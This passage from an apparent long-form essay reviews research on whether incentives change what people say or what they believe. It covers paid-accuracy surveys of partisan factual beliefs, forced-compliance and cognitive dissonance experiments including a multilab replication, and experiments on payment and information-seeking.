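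Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, modeled a respondent who must choose between two answers, one of which favors her party. Let p be her credence that her party's answer is correct and c the value she puts on cheering. Her party's answer is worth p + c to her and the other answer is worth 1 − p, because she also cares somewhat about honesty. She therefore gives her party's answer if c is greater than 1 − 2p. If a correct answer also earns her a payment I, the threshold rises to

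(1 + I)(1 − 2p)

Suppose c is 0.8 and the payment is 1. If a respondent is fairly sure that her party's answer is wrong, with p at 0.2, the payment raises the threshold from 0.6 to 1.2, which is above c, and she stops cheering. If she hardly knows whether it is wrong, with p at 0.45, the threshold rises only from 0.1 to 0.2, still below c, and she keeps cheering. A partisan gap that survives payment may therefore come from people who know they don't know the answer and have little to lose by cheering. To find these people, Bullock and colleagues also paid some respondents a smaller sum for saying "don't know".

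In their first experiment, part of a national survey in October 2008, each correct answer earned an entry, worth perhaps 17 cents, in a drawing for a $200 gift certificate. This incentive reduced the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican from 11.8% of the answer scale to 5.3%. In the second experiment, run online in 2012 with payments of 10 cents to a dollar, the gap fell from 14.5% to 5.8%. It fell to 2.8% in a group that was also paid for answering "don't know", which made up nearly half of that group's answers.

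That last figure should be read with some caution. Malka and Adelman (2022) point out in *Expressive Survey Responding* that respondents in the unpaid group had no "don't know" option, and that the researchers counted every "don't know" as a neutral answer. Someone who took the sure money might otherwise have given a sincere best guess, based on trust in her own party. In that case, the payment would have led her to withhold a weak belief rather than exposed a lie.

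Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, ran similar experiments in two national surveys, in 2004 and 2008. They asked about unemployment, the federal debt and other economic facts, and measured bias as the percentage of errors that flattered the respondent's party minus the percentage that hurt it. Paying respondents $1 or $2 for each correct answer reduced bias from 11.5 points to 6.1. In the 2008 survey, some respondents saw a message in red letters about how important accurate answers were to the research, instead of being offered money. The message reduced bias from 9.9 points to 3.4, and a payment of $2 reduced it to 3.8.

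If payments worked only because liars lost money, an appeal for accuracy with no money at stake should have had much less effect. Perhaps both treatments worked by getting respondents to treat the question as a test of fact rather than a request for their opinion. However, Bullock and Lenz (2019) report in *Partisan Bias in Surveys* that brief requests for accuracy had no clear effect in two other sets of studies.

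The gaps in these early experiments were small, since few people have strong feelings about the exact size of the federal debt. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, asked about hotly disputed questions, including whether scientists agree that humans are warming the planet and whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. According to Malka and Adelman, the parties were 30 to 50 points apart in seven of ten comparisons, and payment closed only about a third of the gap on average. In *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, a follow-up survey from July 2020, Peterson and Iyengar found that paying people 25 cents or a dollar for correct answers did not narrow disagreements about COVID-19.

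Most of the disagreement on divisive questions remained. But cutting a gap of 30 to 50 points by a third removes 10 to 17 points, about as much as the whole gap in the earlier studies, though the researchers did not all measure gaps in the same way. Peterson said in PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) that the gaps might shrink further on topics where people have more to lose by being wrong.

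### Forty-four studies together

Graham (2026), in *Partisan Expressive Responding*, reanalyzed the original data from 44 American studies in 25 papers, with about 71,000 respondents. Without treatment, the average difference between the parties was about 19% of the answer scale. Treatments meant to reduce expressive responding, such as payments, appeals for honesty and anonymous question formats, cut the difference by roughly a quarter on average, to about 14%. Payments cut it by about a third.

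The parties also agreed more than talk of separate realities suggests. Across 242 questions, the correlation between the average Democrat's answer and the average Republican's was 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it. When Democrats gave a high answer, Republicans usually did too. The parties could still differ persistently, because their answers can rise and fall together across questions while staying some distance apart.

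A quarter is probably an underestimate of the exaggeration, since some treatments may have been too weak to remove all of it. But the evidence that larger payments work better is weak. In the 2012 experiment by Bullock and colleagues, a payment of 10 cents shrank the gap by 56% and a dollar shrank it by 80%, but the difference was only marginally significant, and 75 cents shrank the gap less than 10 cents did. In the COVID-19 survey, gaps on other political topics averaged 32 points and fell by 9 points with the low payment and 6 with the high one. Graham finds neither experiment convincing on this point.

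The formula p + b/(2k) predicts that doubling the payment should halve the exaggeration. If any small payment has about the same effect as a larger one, people may be taking the offer as a sign that the researchers are serious, and may not be weighing the money against the pleasure of cheering. Researchers could not then safely treat the gap that remains under a one-dollar payment as the gap in sincere beliefs.

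### Lying and biased guessing

Suppose someone asks a Republican whether unemployment fell while Barack Obama was president. It did. If she knows this and says it rose, she is deliberately misreporting. But she may not know, and may work out an answer on the spot. Because she disliked Obama, she thinks of factory closures more readily than new jobs, and concludes that unemployment must have risen. Researchers call this congenial inference. She isn't lying, because she believes her answer, even though she formed that belief only when asked.

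Paying for accuracy could change her answer by giving her a reason to stop lying or to search her memory more fairly. A smaller gap under payment therefore does not show whether the original answer was a lie or the result of careless reasoning.

The difference matters a great deal for the separation claim. If partisans misreport, the wish to support their party changes what they say but not what they believe, much as the claim holds. If they make congenial inferences, the same wish has shaped a belief indirectly, by affecting what they call to mind. The payment has then changed the belief again, so it is not a neutral measure of what people thought all along, because part of what it measures is an opinion it helped to produce.

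Beliefs that people form when they need them are still beliefs, and people form them in voting booths and meetings as well as in surveys. This is true even if such a person had only scattered memories about unemployment before the question, and no belief. Survey researchers generally accept that this happens with specialized topics.

Bullock and Lenz also suggest that people may give partisan answers without wanting to flatter a party. A Democrat who knows nothing about inflation in the 1980s may sincerely think that Republicans manage the economy badly and guess accordingly. Her answer reflects partisan evidence and background beliefs. If a payment makes her think harder about this rule of thumb, her answer may become less partisan, although she was honest both times.

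If people know the truth and conceal it, paying them for correct answers should make their answers more accurate as well as less partisan. Prior and colleagues found that payment raised the share of correct answers from 32.3% to 36.5% across their two surveys, but in the 2008 survey the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The appeal for accuracy hardly affected the share of correct answers. It mostly replaced errors that flattered the respondent's party with errors that hurt it. Graham's *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, which describes experiments on telling fact from opinion, similarly reports that people were less partisan than they had seemed, but no more accurate. Much of the partisanship that payment removed in these studies probably came from people who didn't know the right answer. They may have been cheering for their party while aware of their ignorance, or they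 may have replaced one biased guess with a different guess.

Peterson and Iyengar's results point somewhat more toward misreporting. Respondents could look up information before answering, and payment did not change the partisan gap in which sources they chose. If payment had worked by making people investigate more fairly, that gap might have narrowed. But payment could also have led respondents to read the same sources more carefully or search their memories better, and their choice of sources would not show either change.

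Another test is to tell respondents about the payment only after they have read the question, as Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood did. Any biased reasoning then has a chance to happen first, so the payment should mainly discourage lying. This works only once per person, because from the second question on, respondents know they may be paid.

### Photographs, lists and records

The clearest evidence of deliberate misreporting comes from a question that required almost no inference. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people two unlabeled photographs, one of his crowd and one of Obama's much larger crowd in 2009, and asked which had more people. Bullock and Lenz report that 15% of Trump voters chose Trump's, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. It is hard to explain these Trump voters' answers as errors of memory or inference, because both photographs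 were in front of them.

The result shows that some people will state an obvious falsehood for their side without being paid. About 85% of Trump voters either would not do so or did not recognize the photographs. The difference between the two groups of voters was 25 points among people with a college education and 9 points among those without, presumably because the college-educated were more likely to know what the pictures showed. Yet across the studies that Graham collected, neither more educated people nor stronger partisans were more prone to expressive responding. Cheering and congenial inference both predict that they would be, because both require people to know which answer helps their party, and strong partisans have more reason to want to help.

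List experiments hide individual answers to encourage honesty. Researchers give one group several statements and ask how many they believe, but not which ones. A second group gets the same list plus one sensitive statement. If the first group believes 2.00 statements on average and the second 2.37, then about 37% of people believe the added one. Adam Berinsky used this method to study the false rumor that Obama is a Muslim. He estimated that 37% of Republicans believed the rumor, while 44% said they did when asked directly, which suggests that 7% of Republicans were cheering. An unpublished experiment by Brendan Nyhan found no such difference, and neither did Graham's reanalysis of list experiments as a group.

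List experiments provide weaker evidence of sincerity than they may seem to. Averages over whole lists are imprecise, so a moderate amount of cheering could go undetected. Anonymity also removes only the audience, so someone who enjoys backing her party in private can still do so.

Berinsky also tested a reward for giving a particular answer, which is closer to the incentives that employers and governments use. He let some respondents finish the survey five minutes early if they rejected the rumor that Obama was a Muslim. Among Republicans, 42% of those given this offer still said that he was, compared with 44% of those without it, so the incentive failed to change even what people said. Five minutes may have been too little to matter to them, or they may have sincerely believed the rumor and been unwilling to deny it for such a small reward.

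Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, used several methods to test whether people who said that fraud decided the 2020 election believed it. They asked for honesty in two ways, ran a list experiment, let people express related feelings first, and offered bets on predictions that believers in the fraud had been making. None of these methods revealed much expressive responding. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim appeared to believe it, though only about half of them were confident. The bets have a weakness, because the value of a dollar to a Trump supporter may depend on whether the prediction comes true (state-dependent utility). But requests for honesty don't depend on the value of money, and getting the same result from tests with different weaknesses makes the conclusion more secure than any one test would.

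Researchers can sometimes detect false statements by checking records, without paying anyone. One study asked registered voters in Florida whether they usually voted by mail or in person, then compared their answers with official records. Republican politicians had been attacking voting by mail, and a sizable share of Republicans who usually voted that way said they usually voted in person. Some may have misremembered, but people who had voted by mail in election after election are unlikely to have forgotten it. This method works only for recorded behavior, so it can't be used to check what people say they think about global warming.

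More recent work suggests that the balance may vary by occasion. After Trump's victory in 2024, Republicans and Democrats again differed in their views of the economy. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Graham which found that these differences may reflect sincere judgments.

### Behavior once the incentive ends

The most natural way to test whether an incentive has changed a belief is to remove the incentive and wait. If people go back to their old statements and habits, they were probably only complying. If they don't, the belief may have changed, although habit could produce the same result. Observers sometimes learn what people under a repressive government had thought all along in the same way, once the repression ends. Survey payments add an incentive instead of removing one. They leave respondents' reward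 for cheering for their own side in place and add a second reward for accuracy. In survey research, the nearest equivalent to removing the incentive is to look at choices that require some sacrifice and that people make when no researcher is asking.

The evidence from such choices is uneven. One early study found that Americans spent more when their party won the presidency, as they would if they really expected better times, but Bullock and Lenz report that the finding depended on unusual data from one state in one year and does not appear in later elections. Other evidence does show partisan differences in behavior. Managers of mutual funds put more money into companies run by people of their own party, even though this lowers their returns. Republicans enrolled in insurance under Obama's health care law at lower rates than Democrats, and parents seem to vaccinate their children more when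 their own party holds the presidency. In the early months of COVID-19, mobile phone data showed less social distancing in Republican counties than in Democratic ones, and paying people for accuracy did not narrow the gap between the parties' predictions of case numbers. People rarely risk their money or their children's health just to make a point, so some partisan differences in belief are probably real.

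But loyalty can also lead people to act against their own interests. Someone might refuse government insurance because her friends would disapprove, even though she privately thinks it is a good deal. In the 2008 experiment by Bullock and colleagues, a given shift toward the Democratic end in people's answers to factual questions was associated with a 22-point higher chance of intending to vote for Obama when they weren't paid for accuracy, but only a 13-point higher chance when they were. Malka and Adelman conclude that unpaid answers are the better guide to how people will act, because the loyalties that produce partisan answers also decide votes. That may well be true of votes, but it doesn't make unpaid answers better measures of belief, because people can act as believers would without believing.

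An experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews suggests why votes may be such poor evidence of belief. They paid people for correct answers to political questions. Some people answered alone, and others voted in groups that earned the money only if a majority was right. The partisan gap was about 5 points among those who answered alone and about 13 among those who voted. We should expect this from the scoring formula. If a person's answer decides the outcome only with probability d, accuracy is worth kd to her instead of k, and her exaggeration grows from b/(2k) to b/(2kd). In a group where she has a one-in-four chance of being decisive, it is four times as large. In a national election d is close to zero, so a voter can know how the economy has done and still have almost no reason to let it affect her ballot.

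## What paid or forced compliance does to private opinion

A voter who knows how the economy has done can still vote as if she didn't. But doing so may change her beliefs about the economy, because what people say and do may affect what they think. Pascal counted on this when he told people who wanted faith to act like believers. Psychologists began testing the idea in the early 1950s by getting people to argue for views they did not hold and then asking for their private opinions.

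*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) describes the early results. Irving Janis and Bert King had people improvise speeches for positions they disagreed with. The speakers' opinions moved toward those positions, and further than the opinions of people who only listened or who concentrated on delivering a prepared text. Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves by thinking up arguments. Herbert Kelman expected larger rewards for taking such a position to change opinions more, but in 1953 he found the opposite. His result was hard to interpret because more people complied for the large reward than for the small one, so the two groups of compliers may have differed from the start.

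### The smallest reward that works

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which he published in 1957, offered an explanation. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people are supposed to feel when they hold thoughts that do not fit together. Suppose a student finds a task dull but tells a stranger that it was fun. His opinion conflicts with his knowledge of what he said. If someone paid him to say it, the payment fits with what he said and makes the conflict easier to live with. Festinger and Carlsmith suggest that the amount of dissonance depends on

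D / (D + C)

where D is the total weight of the thoughts that conflict with the statement and C is the total weight of those that support it. The student cannot take the statement back, but he can reduce the dissonance by deciding that the task was fairly enjoyable after all.

The theory gives no units for D and C, but the engineer's case can illustrate the formula. Without a bonus, signing was worth 10 less to her than refusing, so a bonus of 11 is just enough to get her signature. Suppose that D, her doubts about the bridge, is also 10, and that C is the size of the bonus. Her dissonance after signing is then 10/21, or about 0.48. With a bonus of 40, it would be 10/50, or 0.20. The theory therefore predicts that she will come to think better of the bridge after the small bonus than after the large one.

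This went against the reinforcement theory of the time. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues explain in the textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance* that the theory implied high rewards should change attitudes most. This prediction also bears on the direct version of the separation claim, because if people believed things simply for pay, more pay should produce more belief.

### One dollar or twenty

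Festinger and Carlsmith tested the prediction on 71 male students in an introductory psychology course at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour filling a tray with spools, emptying it and filling it again, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter timed them with a stopwatch and took notes, as if this were the whole experiment.

The experimenter then explained that some participants heard beforehand, from a hired student, that the tasks were enjoyable. Acting embarrassed, he said that the student could not come that day, and offered the participant either $1 or $20 (more than $200 in today's money) to take the student's place and be on call in future. The participant went into the next room and told a waiting woman, secretly working for the researchers, that the tasks had been fun. She objected that a friend had found them boring, and most participants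 assured her that the tasks were really very interesting. A control group did the tasks but told nobody anything.

Afterwards an interviewer who did not know the participants' groups asked for their opinions. The participants thought the interview was part of a separate project to improve the department's experiments, which gave them some reason to be frank. The average ratings, on a scale from −5 to +5, were as follows.

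| Question | Control | Paid $1 | Paid $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable were the tasks? | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Would you like to take part in a similar experiment? | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

The $1 group's enjoyment ratings differed significantly from those of both the control group (p = 0.02) and the $20 group (p = 0.03), while the $20 and control groups did not differ significantly. The differences on the second question were about as large, but the answers varied more and none was significant at the 5% level. The groups gave much the same answers about how much they had learned. The researchers had expected this, because thinking that they had learned a lot would not have made the lie easier to justify.

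The $20 group behaved much as the separation claim predicts. They said something false for money and apparently kept the opinion they would have had anyway. The $1 group is evidence against the practical version of the claim, since paying them to make a statement seems to have changed their opinion. But it is not evidence that people believe things because they are paid to. Nobody had offered the students anything for enjoying the tasks, and those who were paid less changed their opinions more. If the result is right, the incentive worked indirectly, by getting the students to do something that then affected what they thought.

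The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Each group in the analysis had only 20 students, and the researchers had excluded 11 others. Five of these suspected the purpose of the payment and three refused to be hired. The other three were all in the $1 group. Two told the woman that the experiment was boring and that they had been hired to praise it, and one demanded her phone number so that he could explain things later. There were reasons to exclude these three, since two never told the lie and the third meant to take it back. But they had probably not persuaded themselves that the tasks were fun, and no one in the $20 group was excluded for anything similar. If each had rated the tasks at −2, including them would have lowered the $1 group's average from 1.35 to about 0.9.

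### Hearing one's own arguments

Festinger and Carlsmith tested whether the students in the $1 group had persuaded themselves by working harder at the lie, as Janis and King's speakers seemed to have done. They secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know how much each student had been paid judged how strongly he praised the tasks, how convincing he was and how much of the time he spent on the subject. The $20 group scored slightly higher on every measure. So the $1 group did not argue better aloud, although the recordings cannot show what they were thinking during the conversations or in the minutes afterwards.

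Daryl Bem proposed a different explanation in the 1960s, called self-perception theory. He argued that people often infer their own attitudes as an outsider would, from what they did and the circumstances in which they did it. An onlooker who hears a student praise a task for $1 will guess that the student liked it, but will attribute the praise to the money if the student got $20. Bem thought that the student reasons about himself in much the same way, and that this need not involve any discomfort.

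The engineer's arithmetic shows why such an inference could be sensible. She signs when her credence that the bridge is unsafe is below (20 + b)/100, where b is the bonus. Suppose she later remembers signing and remembers the bonus, but only vaguely remembers what she thought. She can infer from her signature that her credence was below 0.31 if the bonus was 11, but only that it was below 0.60 if the bonus was 40. Her signature is better evidence that she was confident in the bridge's safety when the bonus was smaller. Bem's theory predicts the same pattern as Festinger's without any motive to reduce dissonance.

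The two theories imply different things about whether incentives corrupt belief. In Festinger's theory, people change their minds to feel better, regardless of whether the new opinion is true. In Bem's, they respond to evidence about themselves, though they may underestimate how much even a small payment or an experimenter's awkward request affected what they did. Bem's theory also works best when people have no firm opinion to begin with, in which case the incentive helps form an opinion rather than overturning one.

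The effect of compliance on belief also depends on the kind of question. Whether an hour of turning pegs was enjoyable is partly a question about oneself, so having praised the task is at least some evidence of having enjoyed it. But signing a certificate for a bridge gives the signer hardly any evidence about the bridge, unless she has forgotten why she signed. An experiment on how much students enjoyed a dull task is therefore an uncertain guide to how a bonus would affect an expert's estimate of a risk.

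### Mild threats and refused offers

If dissonance theory is right, penalties should work like rewards, and a threat that barely secures obedience should change opinion more than a severe one. Elliot Aronson and Carlsmith tested this on nursery-school children in 1963. They asked each child to rank some toys, then forbade the child to play with one the child liked. In one session the experimenter said only that he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed, and in another he said that he would be very angry and would take all the toys away. In both sessions the children left the toy alone while he was out of the room. A fair number of them ranked the toy lower after the mild threat than they had before, but none did after the severe threat.

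A child might rank a toy low just to please an adult. Jonathan Freedman published a better test in 1965, which measured behavior. He forbade schoolboys to play with an attractive robot, again with a mild or a severe threat. Several weeks later, with the threat gone, a different adult let them play with it. Most of the boys who had heard the severe threat played with the robot, while most of those who had heard the mild one still left it alone. This difference did not appear when the experimenter had stayed in the room during the original session, so the mild threat seems to have had a lasting effect only on boys who had resisted temptation by themselves.

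Freedman's study comes close to testing what happens when an incentive is removed. The severe threat produced compliance that ended when the threat did. The mild threat produced something more like internalization, in which people follow a norm as their own when no incentive is present. It is less clear which of the boys' attitudes had changed. They may have lost interest in the robot, come to think that playing with it was wrong, or come to see themselves as boys who do as they are told. Both studies used small groups of children, so they are better evidence that such an effect can happen than of how often it does.

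Dissonance theory also predicts that the more money people turn down rather than say something they don't believe, the more strongly they will hold their own opinion, because they have more reason to think it was worth what they gave up. Darley and Cooper (1972), in *Cognitive consequences of forced noncompliance*, offered 20 undergraduates either $0.50 or $1.50 to write an essay in favor of dress codes in secondary schools, and arranged the study so that everyone refused. The students who turned down $1.50 became more opposed to dress codes than those who turned down $0.50 or a control group of ten.

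Here the incentive changed the opinion but not the action, the reverse of what the separation claim describes. The opinion also moved away from the one the money was meant to promote. This resembles the case of the settlers and students who grew angrier at a peace deal when it came with more money, though they had not given up any money of their own. Self-perception theory also fits Darley and Cooper's result, because a student who notices that he has turned down $1.50 may conclude that he really dislikes dress codes. But each group had about ten students, so the finding needs support from larger studies before anyone relies on it.

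### From payment to choice

By the late 1960s, most researchers had switched from varying the size of the reward to varying how free people felt to refuse, because there were too many rival explanations of why a large payment might produce less change. In the usual experiment, which psychologists call the induced-compliance paradigm, students write an essay against their own view, often in favor of higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they may decline and tells the others to write. In theory, an order justifies the essay just as $20 justified the lie, so students who feel free to decline should have more dissonance to reduce and should change their minds more.

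Many studies reported that induced compliance changed people's private opinions. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) cite a meta-analysis that put the average effect at 0.81 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology. But the individual studies were small. The one they chose to repeat, Croyle and Cooper (1983), had ten students in each group and an effect of 2.40 standard deviations.

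For the replication, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. Independent experts approved the design and main analyses before anyone collected data. In most laboratories, students gave their opinion of a rise in tuition fees at least a week before the main session, among questions on other subjects. Two laboratories used other unpopular policies, such as classes at 6 a.m. In the main session, students read that a university committee was considering the policy and wanted arguments. One group had to write in favor of the policy. A second group had the same task, but the experimenter told them it was completely up to them, asked if they were willing and had them sign a form. A third group was equally free to refuse and wrote about other topics the committee might look into. Everyone wrote for at most five minutes and then rated the policy again.

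Students who were reminded that they had a choice felt freer to decline. They rated their freedom at 6.50 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 4.44 for those who were simply told to write in favor. But feeling freer made no detectable difference to their opinions. The ratings below also run from 1 to 9, with higher numbers more favorable to the policy.

| Group | Opinion before | Opinion after | Average change |
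|---|---|---|---|
| Essay in favor, free to refuse | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Essay in favor, told to write | 1.66 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| Neutral essay, free to refuse | 1.62 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

The difference in opinion change between the free and the instructed writers was 0.017 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.071 to 0.11). The top of that range is only about 0.2 points on the nine-point scale. The result was much the same when Vaidis and colleagues left out students who had refused or had ignored the instructions, and the effects did not vary significantly between laboratories.

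Students who wrote freely in favor of the policy changed their opinions by 0.31 standard deviations more than those who wrote neutral essays (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.41), or about half a point on the scale. The neutral group's ratings also rose by about half a point, perhaps because they started so near the bottom of the scale that any wavering could only raise them. So about half of the shift in the other two groups would probably have happened anyway.

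People who act against their opinions tend to shift a little toward what they have said, which counts against a strict form of the practical version. But these students still strongly opposed the policy after arguing for it, with an average rating of about 2.6, where 5 is neutral. So a rector could not win students over to higher fees just by getting them to write one short essay in favor of them.

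The replication did not vary payment, so it did not test whether $1 changes opinion more than $20. Students took part for course credit, money or nothing, depending on the laboratory, but nobody got more for writing in favor, and those given a free choice read on the form that any compensation did not depend on the essay. The replication still makes the 1959 result harder to trust, because dissonance theorists explained the effects of payment and choice in the same way, by how much outside justification people had for what they did. If a clear difference in felt freedom has no effect on opinion, there is less reason to expect a difference in pay to have one.

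### Why the essays shifted opinion

Willem Sleegers, one of the lead authors, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the essay effect "tends to support the core hypothesis" of dissonance theory. Festinger's idea was about inconsistency, and only later researchers insisted on free choice. Students who wrote in favor of the policy also felt more uncomfortable while writing than those who wrote neutral essays (by 0.22 standard deviations for the free writers) and more conflicted (by 0.58). Vaidis and colleagues think this counts against Bem, whose theory does not involve discomfort.

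The writers' discomfort seems weak evidence against Bem. He could accept that arguing for higher fees is unpleasant, as long as the unpleasantness is not what changes people's minds. The data give little sign that it is. Among the free writers, those who felt more uncomfortable or conflicted were less favorable to the policy afterwards. This does not refute Festinger, because the students who hated the policy most may have felt worst about the essay and also been hardest to persuade. Students who had already changed their minds may also have remembered feeling better than they did.

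Janis and King's explanation may be the simplest. The students who wrote in favor of a fee rise spent several minutes thinking of reasons for one, and the neutral group did not. The groups therefore differed in which arguments they had just considered, as well as in whether they had acted against their opinions. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this explanation out. If it is right, an instruction to write changes belief much as Proast thought a fine could, by getting people to consider a case they would otherwise have ignored. The students would then have responded to arguments, though only to those on one side.

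### Objections to the replication

Most of the published objections concern how free the instructed students felt. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the students' average rating of 4.44 was near the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier studies. If these students felt they had chosen to write, they too would have had dissonance to reduce, and the two groups should have changed by similar amounts. David Lishner raised the same doubt in a comment titled "But Did They Really Perceive No (Low) Choice?"

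In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) used the same data but compared students by how much freedom they reported rather than by group. Students who wrote in favor of the policy moved toward it only if they reported high freedom of choice. Lishner's reanalysis also linked felt choice with more change of opinion, according to QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a republished post by the Harmon-Joneses.

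*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) is the replication team's reply. The team collected 61 earlier studies that reported felt choice. In nine of them, the low-choice group felt freer than the replication's low-choice group had, yet the researchers in all nine had taken their results to support dissonance theory. The team also warned that the reanalysis by Pauer and colleagues is correlational. Students who were firmly against higher fees may have felt less free when writing in favor of them and also been less likely to change their minds, in which case feeling free would not have affected their opinions. Among students who wrote neutral essays, those who felt freer changed their opinions less, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

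The two main objections are also hard to reconcile. If opinion change rises steadily with felt freedom, as the reanalysis by Pauer and colleagues assumes, a two-point gap in felt freedom should have produced some difference between the groups. The Harmon-Joneses' objection is strongest if freedom matters only above some threshold and nearly everyone in the study was above it. Sleegers and colleagues note that dissonance researchers have never agreed on which view is right. An experiment with several levels of choice, including one at which students feel they have none, could help settle the question.

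The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that students may have blamed their discomfort on the COVID-19 pandemic or a nervous experimenter, that the essays were too long, and that an unrelated task at the start may have made the essay seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues answered that misplaced blame should also have removed the difference between the essays for the policy and the neutral ones, but it did not. People are nearly always doing something beforehand, so an effect that a short unrelated task could remove would seldom occur in ordinary life. In their 2026 post, the Harmon-Joneses added that only one of the two experiments in Croyle and Cooper's article showed the expected change, and asked why anyone would choose to replicate it. The mixed results are a fair reason to criticize that choice, but they are also a reason to doubt the original finding.

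The older studies give dissonance theorists little evidence against the new result. Sleegers and colleagues examined 104 studies in which people wrote essays and researchers varied how much choice they had about doing so. The median group had 13.5 people. A study needs 86 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. None of the 104 had that many, and none had registered its analysis in advance. With 20 per group, as in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, the chance is only about one in four. If journals mostly publish studies that find an effect, the published studies will tend to exaggerate any real effect.

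### Conscripts and fraternity members

A later commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, examines whether the effect occurs outside the laboratory, using natural comparisons of conscripted and unconscripted men, studies that followed fraternity members over time, and new archival work on religious groups whose prophecies had failed. It concludes that people do not generally come to justify what they were made to do or what took great effort. Hazing, for example, did not predict greater solidarity in fraternities.

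The conscription evidence is useful for the separation claim because armies apply far stronger incentives than psychologists can, and for months or years. If conscripts do not come to favor what they were made to do, then long compliance can leave opinions much as they were, as the claim predicts. But the evidence is a poor test of dissonance theory. A man who joins the army to avoid prison has an excellent reason for joining, like the students who got $20, so Festinger would have expected him to keep his opinions.

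Fraternity members are a better test, since they usually choose to join and could leave. Hazing apparently does not bring them closer together, as it should if choosing to go through something unpleasant made people value the group more. If those who liked the group least had already left, the effect should have looked larger. Members also have many other things to judge a fraternity by, such as the company and the parties, while Festinger and Carlsmith's students had only an hour with spools and pegs.

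## How stakes change the evidence people seek and the conclusions they draw

Festinger and Carlsmith's students had already spent an hour on spools and pegs when the experimenter offered them money, so they knew what the tasks were like. But people often learn about the money before they look at the evidence. The engineer may learn of her bonus while most of the load tests are still unread. She might then read only the tests that seem likely to reassure her, or read all of them and give the reassuring ones too much weight. In both cases the bonus would affect her belief indirectly. Her employer could prevent selective reading by making her read the whole file, but that would do little about biased weighing.

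### Three dollars or thirty to eat insects

Many countries limit payment for donating eggs, carrying a child for someone else or joining a medical trial, often where doing so unpaid is legal. One reason is the worry, which ethicists call undue inducement, that a large payment will distort people's judgment of the risks and lead them to accept an offer they would otherwise have refused. Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, separates the claim that payment biases how people inform themselves from the claim that this bias harms them, so that an offer could be acceptable at a low payment but not at a high one.

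In Ambuehl's first experiment, 671 American students could earn either $3 or $30 by eating whole insects, such as mealworms and mole crickets. They knew their offer was random, so they couldn't infer from the amount how unpleasant the insects were. Before deciding, 400 of them could choose between two short videos, one on why they might want to try eating insects and one on why they might not. Among these 400, 81.2% of those offered $3 chose the encouraging video, compared with 88.7% of those offered $30.

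Some of these students may have already made up their minds and wanted a video that agreed with them. To test this, Ambuehl gave the other 271 students no videos. Among them, raising the offer from $3 to $30 increased acceptance from 36% to 59%. With videos, acceptance rose from 38% to 71%. The videos seem to have added about ten percentage points to the effect of the money, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.105).

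The students then had to look at, touch and smell the insects before naming the lowest price at which they would eat them. A student who had agreed to $30 but now wanted $45 had made a $15 mistake. About a fifth of choices were mistakes at $3, and just under a tenth at $30. This doesn't show that better-paid students judged the insects more accurately, because they could find the insects worse than expected and still be willing to eat them for $30. When Ambuehl instead measured losses and gains using the prices named by students who had been offered $3 and seen no video, the higher payment increased both. But under either measure, no weighting of the losses justified allowing the offer at $3 and forbidding it at $30.

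### Why a rational person would also look for encouragement

Ambuehl's second experiment used a gamble, which makes it possible to calculate what a fully rational person would do. Students in Germany started with €110 and could accept a 50% risk of losing €100 in return for a payment of €20, €30, €70 or €80. Once they knew the payment, they chose one of two computerized advisors. The Bold Advisor recommended every gamble that would turn out well and half of those that would turn out badly. The Cautious Advisor warned against every gamble that would turn out badly and half of those that would turn out well.

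Suppose a student keeps the payment m even if she loses the €100, and cares only about her average earnings. Following the Bold Advisor, she will wrongly accept a quarter of all gambles, losing 100 − m each time, whereas with the Cautious Advisor she will wrongly refuse a quarter, forgoing m each time. The Bold Advisor is therefore better when 100 − m is less than m, or when the payment is above €50.

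| Payment | Average gain from following the Bold Advisor | Average gain from following the Cautious Advisor |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | −€10 | €5 |
| €30 | −€2.50 | €7.50 |
| €70 | €27.50 | €17.50 |
| €80 | €35 | €20 |

When the payment rises, a student loses less by accepting a bad gamble and more by missing a good one. She then has reason to guard against the second mistake instead of the first, so she may switch from the Cautious to the Bold Advisor even if the money hasn't made her want good news. The students' choices partly fit this explanation. When the payment rose from €30 or less to €70 or more, the share who chose the Bold Advisor rose from 29.7% to 47.4%. In some rounds, students who lost the €100 also forfeited the payment, which made the Cautious Advisor the better choice at all four amounts. This, along with an ordinary dislike of risk, may help explain why most students still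 avoided the Bold Advisor at the higher payments.

The engineer is in a similar position. Without a bonus, signing for an unsafe bridge leaves her 80 worse off than refusing, and refusing to sign for a safe one leaves her 20 worse off than signing. A bonus of 15 for signing changes these losses to 65 and 35. If she has time for only one more test, the bonus gives her more reason to choose one that would rarely fail a safe bridge, even if it sometimes passed an unsafe one.

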